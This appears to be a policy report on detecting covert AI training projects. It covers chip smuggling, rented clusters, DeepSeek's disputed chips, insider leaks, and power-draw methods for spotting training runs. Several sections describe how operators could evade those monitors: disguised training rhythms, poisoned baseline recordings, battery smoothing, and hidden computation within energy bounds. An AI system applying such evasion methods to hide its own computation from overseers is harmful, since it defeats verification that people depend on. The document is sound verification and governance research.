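China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. These trade statistics are evidence of a smuggling route, but they do not identify the smugglers or their customers.

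Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power in the diversions that Epoch AI lists. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. The indictment says that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used as many servers as it ordered. No court has yet ruled on most of these allegations.

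The evidence in the other large case is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. The evidence is firmer in a smaller case, where a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

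Smugglers can succeed with simple methods. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), sellers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and labeled shipments as tea or toys. A $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 H100s as smuggled. The American government has responded by secretly following shipments to see whether they ended up in China, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025).

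Investigators can sometimes use open records to identify the buyers of even a few chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. A military program could presumably keep its contracts out of such records.

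Whether a secret project escapes notice depends heavily on how many chips it needs. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Four orders of 300 would supply the thousand or so chips needed for a model like DeepSeek-R1, but a cluster of 100,000 would take more than 300 such orders. A developer building a cluster that large would probably have to use a large middleman instead, and the largest known middlemen have attracted the attention of prosecutors or journalists.

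The payments would also be hard to hide from a capable intelligence agency. At the price implied by the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, 100,000 of them would cost $1.8 billion, not counting buildings or power. Yet only two of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence.

### Rented chips

A developer can avoid buying chips by renting them, and even companies that operate openly do this on a huge scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, together about 15% of the world total in the table. Both companies own very little of the hardware they use, so sales records for most of those chips would lead an investigator to Microsoft, Amazon, Google or another cloud company.

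OpenAI and Anthropic publicize their large rental deals, but a developer that wanted to hide could sign through a subsidiary. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated by Fortune (2025). They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, their company had first signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian landlord asked the company to register in Malaysia instead.

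An observer of this project could have known the building, its owner and the origin of every chip without learning that the developer was Chinese. The best evidence was in contracts, company registrations and the memories of people who met the engineers. A rented cluster is therefore much like a rented server in a cyber operation. The provider knows more than anyone else outside the project, but may not know who is behind the customer.

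Such arrangements are often legal. Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally let Chinese customers rent chips abroad, with restrictions on particular users and uses, and it leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* says that since May 31, 2026, Chinese-owned companies have needed an American license to buy the chips, wherever their subsidiaries are. Even if that is right, they may still be able to rent chips that someone else bought.

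### DeepSeek's disputed chips

Outsiders may know little about a developer's chips even when they know who the developer is, as happened with DeepSeek. The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which builds on V3, a month later. People disagreed about how many chips it had and whether it had obtained them legally.

In its technical report, DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could legally sell there until October 2023. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

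Outsiders can partly check this claim. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, the unit of text that a model processes. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

At the H800's peak 16-bit speed, 2.788 million chip-hours could provide about 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's claim therefore implies that its chips ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is normal. Anyone can check the number of parameters in the published weights, but the number of training tokens comes only from DeepSeek's own account.

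The accusations were mostly about a different quantity, the total number of chips DeepSeek could use. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of export controls. He offered no documents. The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published a similar total, in which only about 10,000 chips were H100s and many of the others were models Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China.

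Both sides' figures could be right. A company with 50,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them and use the rest for experiments and for serving customers. The cost of the published run was therefore poor evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had, and a large stock would not have shown that DeepSeek lied about the run.

Later accusations were more specific about the law but came with no more public evidence. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain chips. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That December, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, a newer generation, and Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this. In February 2026 an American official again accused DeepSeek of training on Blackwells,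 probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not tell Reuters how the government knew.

None of these accusers published an invoice, serial number or photograph connecting a smuggled chip to DeepSeek. Press reports also linked the company to a case in Singapore, where, according to CNAS, authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting $390 million of servers. Those servers might have gone to China, but the arrests are only weak evidence that they went to DeepSeek.

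DeepSeek's troubles with its next model are ambiguous too. In August 2025, Fortune reported that the official reason for R2's delay was its compatibility with Huawei's chips. A company with plenty of smuggled H100s would have had less need for Huawei's chips, but the Chinese government might have wanted DeepSeek to use domestic chips even if it had H100s.

The American government may well have better evidence than it has shown, as it did in several of the cyber cases. But other governments are still being asked to trust an accusation without seeing the evidence, as they were with Britain's statement on NotPetya. DeepSeek has also been accused of copying other companies' models. Copying the output or capabilities of restricted chips would raise different questions from owning the chips.

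### Staff and spies

Staff can tell investigators what a cluster is for, which chip records don't show. An engineer on a project usually knows who employs them and at least part of the project's purpose, and may have seen the results. Investigators can often start with job advertisements and the author lists of technical papers, which are public.

The number of people involved varies widely. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, though many of them do not train models. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 contributors, while DeepSeek's report on V3 names about 200. A project the size of DeepSeek's would be much easier to keep secret than one the size of Google's.

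A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. If *n* people know about a project and each has an independent chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, then:

*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one insider leaks in a given year, is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 18% with 200 insiders and about 99% with 4,500. A secret project would choose its staff more carefully than a commercial company and tell most of them only what they needed to know, which would lower the chance of a leak. But a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit the insiders it found most useful.

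Research papers can reveal who works at an AI lab even when they contain no secrets. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. An intelligence agency could follow the same people and might notice if a group of them stopped publishing. However, companies also stop publishing to protect their methods, so a halt is now less informative than it once was.

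Governments and companies evidently worry about what AI staff could reveal. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and could not travel abroad freely. In the United States, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China.

Human sources may become more important as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood it with noise and disinformation, and may undermine the security of electronic communications. The argument is plausible, but the CIA has an obvious interest in it, and human sources can also lie.

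Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Five would protect whistleblowers, but only two would monitor where AI researchers work. Whistleblower protection does little good if the whistleblower's own government is running a secret project.

### Do large secret projects leak?

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. People often cite it as a huge project that could not stay secret, but the Soviet Union learned the project's most important secrets from only a few of its workers, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory who passed on details of the plutonium bomb.

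In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He could infer this because fission had been an active area of public research and he already knew who the likely developers were.

But the Manhattan Project did not leak to everyone. Germany never learned how far it had come, and German physicists in British captivity were astonished by the news of Hiroshima in August 1945. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. Klaus Fuchs's spying for the Soviet Union was a well-kept secret until he confessed in January 1950. A rival with good sources could thus penetrate a large secret project without the owner or the rest of the world knowing.

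Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow shows more clearly how long it can take to establish a site's purpose. Iran was building the plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the site on September 21, 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France said they had already known about it. American officials said intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years but became confident only in early 2009 that it was for enrichment.

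The agencies could tell that Iran owned Fordow because the plant was inside an Iranian mountain. They took years to establish its purpose, but did so before it began operating. They might have less time with a secret data center. Fordow's centrifuges would have needed months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and its operators could not have rented them from a commercial supplier abroad.

These cases support the claim that big secret projects tend to leak to determined rivals, but they are a biased sample because they leave out any projects that were never found. Foreign intelligence agencies can miss large projects, as they did in Iraq, where inspectors discovered the scale of the country's uranium enrichment effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. Without the war and the inspections that followed, historians might still not know about it.

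### A model of a covert AI project

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has tried to estimate how large a hidden AI project could be. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues present as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A supplement published with the scenario in 2026 examines whether China could secretly set chips aside before the deal and use them to break it.

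The model separates acquiring the chips from running them undetected. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the policies the scenario recommends. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could then acquire without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

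*Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in data centers too big to hide easily, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to most of the others. It cites the supplement's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

In the version of the scenario with a covert project, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total goes to AI research and development, so the hidden project has about one two-hundredth as much computing power as legal research does. The authors therefore expect it to progress slowly. But the project would be small only by 2029 standards, since 500,000 H100s at 40% utilization could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier example in about 29 days.

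AI Futures Project thinks investigators would very likely detect a project of this size, though it is less sure of this than of the project's slow progress. In this scenario, it gives the project a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to succeed. It is much more confident that no covert project would survive by 2040, because it expects better lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing its secrets. It admits to "substantial uncertainty" about the whole analysis and says team members had different intuitions about it.

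Chip smuggling into China suggests that the acquisition estimate may overstate how well monitoring works. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's total. Even its low estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is about 1.4%, which is the top of the model's range. But the figures are not directly comparable, because the model covers only what one project could obtain without the United States finding evidence of it. Smugglers had several years and faced weaker controls, many of their chips went to separate buyers, and the United States found evidence of some of the largest diversions.

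A covert project would also become more dangerous if developers found ways to train AI with much less computation. Some commenters on the scenario consider such a breakthrough likely. The scenario's plan is meant to limit this risk by allowing legal computing power to grow while restricting research on better algorithms, because a new algorithm could leak to a covert project, whereas new chips in monitored data centers would not. This makes sense if computing power remains a main driver of progress, but a single sufficiently efficient algorithm could make this approach fail.

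One reader raised a different objection to the conclusion that a covert project would not be worth the risk. China might gain just from the deal slowing the United States, so it could sign the deal and run a secret project even with a low chance of success. A 10% chance of success is a weak deterrent if failure has minor consequences, and the consequences depend on how the United States would respond to finding the project.

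The model deals more with detection than attribution, because it assumes that the covert project is Chinese. If inspectors found the hidden chips in Malaysia, rented to a subsidiary in Singapore, they would still have to work out who was giving the orders.

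## Experiments and simulations on hidden training

Outsiders may find a large data center and identify its owner without knowing whether a dangerous training run is under way inside. Several researchers have tried to find out by measuring electricity use. Others have trained models across many small sites joined by ordinary internet connections, which could eventually make large data centers less necessary.

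### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync. They process a batch of data, calculate how the model's weights should change, and then exchange their results so that every chip starts the next step with the same weights. The calculation draws more power than the exchange. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the cycle takes about a second, and the run's power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Because all the chips exchange results at the same time, the drop appears in the power use of the whole site.

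Serving users produces no shared rhythm of this kind. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones, so the work changes from step to step. Separate groups of servers also run independently. The combined swing of 10,000 identical groups is 10,000 times that of one group if they rise and fall together, but typically only about 100 times if they fluctuate independently, because independent fluctuations add up in proportion to the square root of the number of groups. A training run should therefore stand out more clearly as it gets larger.

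The rhythm varies because every step waits for the slowest chip. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test for a single fixed frequency can easily miss a run whose rhythm has drifted.

### Finding the rhythm at the site's meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to track the drifting rhythm. The software divides a power recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without large jumps in frequency. The path should score high during a training run but not when the datacentre is only serving users.

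The researchers tested the method on simulated data centers. In each, one main job, either a large training run or serving users, had 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tunes shared the rest. From five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of the large runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. At moderate drift it caught all of them, while a test for a fixed frequency caught 23%.

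An alarm from this method is therefore at least 96 times as likely during a training run as during the simulated alternative. If inspectors had put the chance of a secret run at 10%, one alarm would raise it to about 91%. But this ratio depends on how accurately the simulation represents ordinary work. Some servers only read users' prompts, and others process large batches of text offline. Both may have a cycle much like that of training, so the ratio could be close to 1 at a site with many such servers.

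An operator could also try to disguise the rhythm. The researchers simulated eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all, and still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work greatly from step to step, which at its strongest hid the run in 73% of five-minute recordings. This didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a test with a very small model on one Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, training took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

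Inspectors could watch for much longer than five minutes. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, the method flagged 44% of the runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. That would leave time to act even during a ten-day run on all of Colossus 2. But in 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up, so watching longer would not have helped. In this longer test, an alarm would be hundreds of times as likely during a disguised run as during ordinary work. A day without an alarm would reduce the odds of a disguised run only about eightfold.

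Batteries between the chips and the meter could be a bigger problem. They could smooth out the peaks and dips so that the meter recorded a steady load, and an operator might legitimately install them to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter closer to the chips or on the batteries themselves. The simulation leaves out batteries large enough to smooth the load this way.

### Recordings from real chips

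Researchers have also measured real chips, though only one at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

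This experiment used a single chip, which has no others to wait for, so it did not test the site-wide rhythm. The most recognizable part of training was the weight update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory and briefly lowers the chip's power draw.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They trained classifiers on three of the disguises at a time and tested them on the one left out. Detection rates were at least 99% for three of the four. The other disguise mixed small weight updates with ordinary inference, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might be harder to detect.

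Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari had earlier tried a cheaper approach, using the readings that chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature. Their accuracy averaged about 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reports these readings and could replay old ones. A sensor owned by the inspectors avoids that problem.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) builds a detector from recordings of permitted work alone, because it is hard to anticipate every way of disguising training. The detector flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings. Kimpson tested it on one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters, with short bursts of training hidden among ordinary inference. The detector caught all 188 scored bursts, with a median delay of three seconds.

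It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The results for that half hour are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as six an hour.

Kimpson's method depends on trustworthy recordings of permitted work. If the inspectors forget to record some normal activity, the detector will raise constant alarms and they will notice the mistake. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can make the detector miss hidden training without the inspectors noticing. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. He recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with work they know is training.

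An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI software and a training run that discarded all its updates also set it off. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

### How much computation a meter can rule out

To enforce an agreement capping the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know how much computation took place, as well as what kind. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from a perfectly accurate power meter.

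The answer depends on the energy each operation takes, which ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule on an A100. The number format made the most difference, but the values mattered too. For example, multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying more varied numbers.

Suppose an operator declares a job and the inspectors confirm that it ran. They have to accept any energy reading that the job could honestly produce. An operator who does the job as cheaply as possible can therefore use the leftover energy for hidden work, as long as there is also enough free time on the chip. This gives two limits on hidden operations:

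*energy limit = spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation*

*time limit = free time × speed of hidden operations*

The smaller limit applies. More declared work raises the energy limit, because it provides more cover, but lowers the time limit. The worst case for the inspectors is where the two limits meet, with declared work taking up 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The hidden work could then equal as much as 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast and 58% of the time remains.

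This is an upper bound, since an operator may not be able to make every condition as favorable as possible at once. In a real test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

The bound would fall to about 0.34 if inspectors repeated the declared work on their own hardware and knew the clock speed of the operator's chip, but no deployable method exists for checking the clock speed. The lowest bound, 0.059, also requires assumptions about what the hidden work is like and how much power the chip draws in the background.

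Even 5.9% could be a lot of computation at a large site. If that figure applied to Colossus 2, its operators could hide about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly twice the speed of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their bound beyond single chips and doubt that developers could train a frontier model from scratch with 8-bit integer operations. Still, it suggests that inspectors could not enforce a precise computing limit at a very large site with an energy meter alone.

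### What access the measurements need

All of these methods need the consent of the site's owner or a government that can compel it. Kimpson writes that inspectors can measure power without the operator's cooperation, but he means they don't have to trust the operator's software. Someone still has to install the sensor and protect it from tampering.

Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp all put sensors on the power cables of individual chips, which would be a huge undertaking at a frontier data center. A site-wide meter is more practical, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter took only one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A utility meter that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm altogether. The energy bound requires a trusted meter and independent confirmation that the declared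 work ran.

None of the studies tests a sensor outside the site, so they do not show that a rival could recognize a training run with national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing). A spy could conceivably plant a meter or steal a meter's readings. But a state with a source inside the building might not need a meter, because the source could report what the chips were doing.

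At a site that several companies share, such as Colossus 2, a meter on the main power supply might reveal a training run but not whose it was. To attribute the run, inspectors would need the site owner's rental records or a separate meter for each customer.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that classifying chip activity from power use would be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the inspectors. They thought temporary access to the operator's code might make it feasible. They also proposed restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that a group could send text to users but could not exchange the much larger volume of data that ordinary training requires. This restriction would be less effective if developers learned to train while exchanging much less data.

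### Training without a single large site

Chips in a modern data center can exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more, over a thousand times the speed of a typical home internet connection. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication training"), which Arthur Douillard and his colleagues introduced in 2023, greatly reduces how much data they need to exchange. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average their changes and start again from the result. In the simplest version, if three sites change a weight from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, all three begin the next round with 1.2.

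However, the copies diverge while the sites work separately. An average of very different copies can be worse than any one of them, so training with less communication between sites usually takes more computation to reach the same quality.

The largest public demonstration appears to be Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained for 30 steps at a time and compressed the resulting update more than 146-fold before sharing it. Because the participants had no reason to trust one another, software tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model.

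Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). This is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, an earlier distributed run, but only about an eighth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. It is less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and about a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example. Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's model, but did slightly worse on several other tests. Distributed training evidently works at this scale, but the publicly known distributed runs are far behind the frontier.

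The organizers of Covenant-72B were easy to identify because Lidin and colleagues published their names and employers, mainly the company Covenant AI. It is less clear who could have identified the participants. INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, but anyone with enough chips could join Covenant-72B through the public blockchain Bittensor.

Although anyone could enroll, the participants may not have been anonymous. They shared their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an internet company that presumably had account and payment records. Even the smallest participant, with eight B200s, had the equivalent of about 18 H100s, slightly more than the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored groups of chips.

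If a run like this were dangerous, investigators would also have to decide how much responsibility the participants shared with the organizers. The same question arises with the volunteers who run NoName057(16)'s attack software. A secret project, though, would probably spread its own chips over several sites rather than recruit strangers on a public blockchain.

Rahman's simulation suggests that sites too small to fall under proposed reporting rules could together carry out large training runs, though the cost would rise steeply with scale. He considers internet monitoring a poor way to find these sites because most traffic is encrypted. Besides chip tracking, he recommends tracing payments, encouraging insiders to come forward, and inspecting suspicious sites.

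Dispersed chips train less efficiently, so the project would have to buy more of them. Rahman expects these purchases to be easy to detect if a private organization makes them in a market economy. Auditors could look for large orders split into many small ones, as they already do with bank transactions. The scale of chip smuggling into China is a reason for less confidence, although many of the smuggled chips went to separate buyers.

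A dispersed project would also need more people to buy, install and maintain its equipment. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, as in the earlier example, a project with 1,000 insiders would have about a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. However, a technician who installed servers in one building might not know that other sites existed. Rahman thinks whistleblower programs would work well against private groups but poorly against states.

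Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. Rahman points to the short-notice inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. He advises inspectors to coordinate their visits to suspected sites, since training with some newer methods can continue after a few sites are lost.

These trails are much like the ones cyber investigators follow, which also involve front companies, rented equipment and people who know only part of the operation. But a dispersed training run would cost more than most cyber operations and need scarce chips, so investigators would have more purchases to trace.

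### Measured and modeled results

The table separates what researchers have observed on real hardware from what they have simulated or calculated.

| Finding | Basis | Real hardware involved |
|---|---|---|
| Power use can reveal training on one chip | Measured by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson | One H200 in each study |
| Power use can reveal training at a whole site | Simulated in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | One A100, used only to estimate the cost of disguises |
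| An operator can hide work worth 41% of a chip's capacity from an energy meter | Measured by Kimpson and colleagues | A100s, tested individually using their built-in sensors |
| An operator can hide at most 116% | Calculated by Kimpson and colleagues from measurements | As above |
| Scattered participants can train a 72-billion-parameter model | Demonstrated by Lidin and colleagues | At least eight B200s per participant |
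| Small sites can together reach much larger scales | Simulated by Rahman | None |

The simulated result for whole sites matters most to inspectors but has the least direct support. The simulation's model of training uses published power measurements from data centers, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They plan to record a real training run on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

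The single-chip experiments cannot fill this gap because they detect a different signal. They also leave out reinforcement learning, an increasingly important part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers between updates to its weights, so long stretches of it might look like serving users.

Rahman's model of distributed training relies on experiments with AI models of at most 16 billion parameters, trained in at most 16 copies. Covenant-72B provided a check at a larger size, and its updates could be compressed much more than he had first assumed. But his largest simulated runs use more than a hundred times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP.

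## Fine-tunes and small open-weight derivatives

A developer can build on an open-weight model without repeating the training run that produced it. The result is a derivative, meaning a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or training on its outputs.

Fine-tunes and small open-weight derivatives are the most serious counterpoint to the claim that AI projects are far easier to attribute than cyber operations. The claim depends on the physical footprint of frontier training, and a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model leaves almost none. Like a hacker, that person needs only one rented server, and can upload the new weights under a false name for anyone to copy. If a small derivative can do serious harm, knowing who owns every large data center would not help investigators find who made it.

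### A training run on one server

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 10²¹ FLOP on eight H100s, the number in a standard Nvidia server, at 40% utilization. The training-time formula gives:

*10²¹ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days*

That is about 700 chip-hours. The server would draw about 10 kW including cooling, and the whole run would use roughly as much electricity as an average American home uses in a month.

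DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour when it estimated the cost of training V3. At that price the fine-tune costs about $1,400. Rental prices vary with demand and provider, but even at $10 per chip-hour it would cost only about $7,000. Buying the chips would cost around $250,000, half the price Scher and colleagues give for 16. The frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example needs 500,000 times as much computation, which would cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour.

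The fine-tune also falls below the compute thresholds in proposed international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals. The lowest for total computation is in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would begin to monitor training at 10²² FLOP, ten times the size of this run. The treaty would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would require a license for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, whatever its size. That rule would cover the fine-tune but would not make inspectors more likely to find it.

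In practice, memory limits what a single server can train. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter and needs considerably more for training. The server is better suited to models with tens of billions of parameters. For a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token, 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train on about 56 billion tokens, which is a lot for a fine-tune.

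### What real fine-tunes have cost

Some useful fine-tunes needed far less computation than this example. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours. The model did better on some competition mathematics than o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

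Commercial derivatives can use much more compute. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, trained a model called Tenet from the open-weight Kimi K3. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this took roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. If a B300 trains about as fast as a B200, those chips match the training speed of about 340 H100s.

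Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor launched in March 2026, is larger still. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot says it trained the earlier Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, as K2.5 does, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before the additional training that produced K2.5. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor's own training took at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

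The table converts the compute used in these cases into H100-hours, assuming 40% utilization for Composer 2, and prices each H100-hour at $2. The costs exclude data, salaries and failed experiments.

| Training | H100-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 7 | $14 |
| Fine-tune in the example | 700 | $1,400 |
| Tenet | About 500,000 | About $1 million |
| Composer 2, Cursor's share | At least 6 million | At least $12 million |
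| Frontier run in the example | 350 million | $700 million |

The counterpoint applies fully only to the first two rows. Tenet's hardware would have been hard to recognize from a satellite, but whoever supplied the 150 scarce chips for two months would have known who was paying. Cursor's share of Composer 2 would have occupied 10,000 H100s for almost a month, and a secret project of that size would leave many of the same traces as a modest frontier project.

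### How many people could have made one

Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models and downloaded the models more than 600 million times. Neither figure shows how many people were involved, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and many derivatives are compressed copies that took no training. But even if only one in a hundred derivatives came from a separate group capable of a serious fine-tune, there would be 1,700 such groups for Qwen alone, compared with perhaps a few dozen developers of frontier models.

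The number of possible locations grows just as quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Pilz and Heim that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide have a capacity of more than 0.1 MW, but that only 335 to 1,325 of those exceed 10 MW. These estimates count only buildings labeled as data centers. The server in the example needs 0.01 MW, so it could run in the back room of an ordinary office.

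The number of groups and their capabilities will probably both increase. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. With that lag, a capability that only two or three companies had in January would be available by May to anyone with enough hardware to run the model. The lag could be quite different for a particular dangerous capability, and it would grow if the companies that now publish their best weights stopped.

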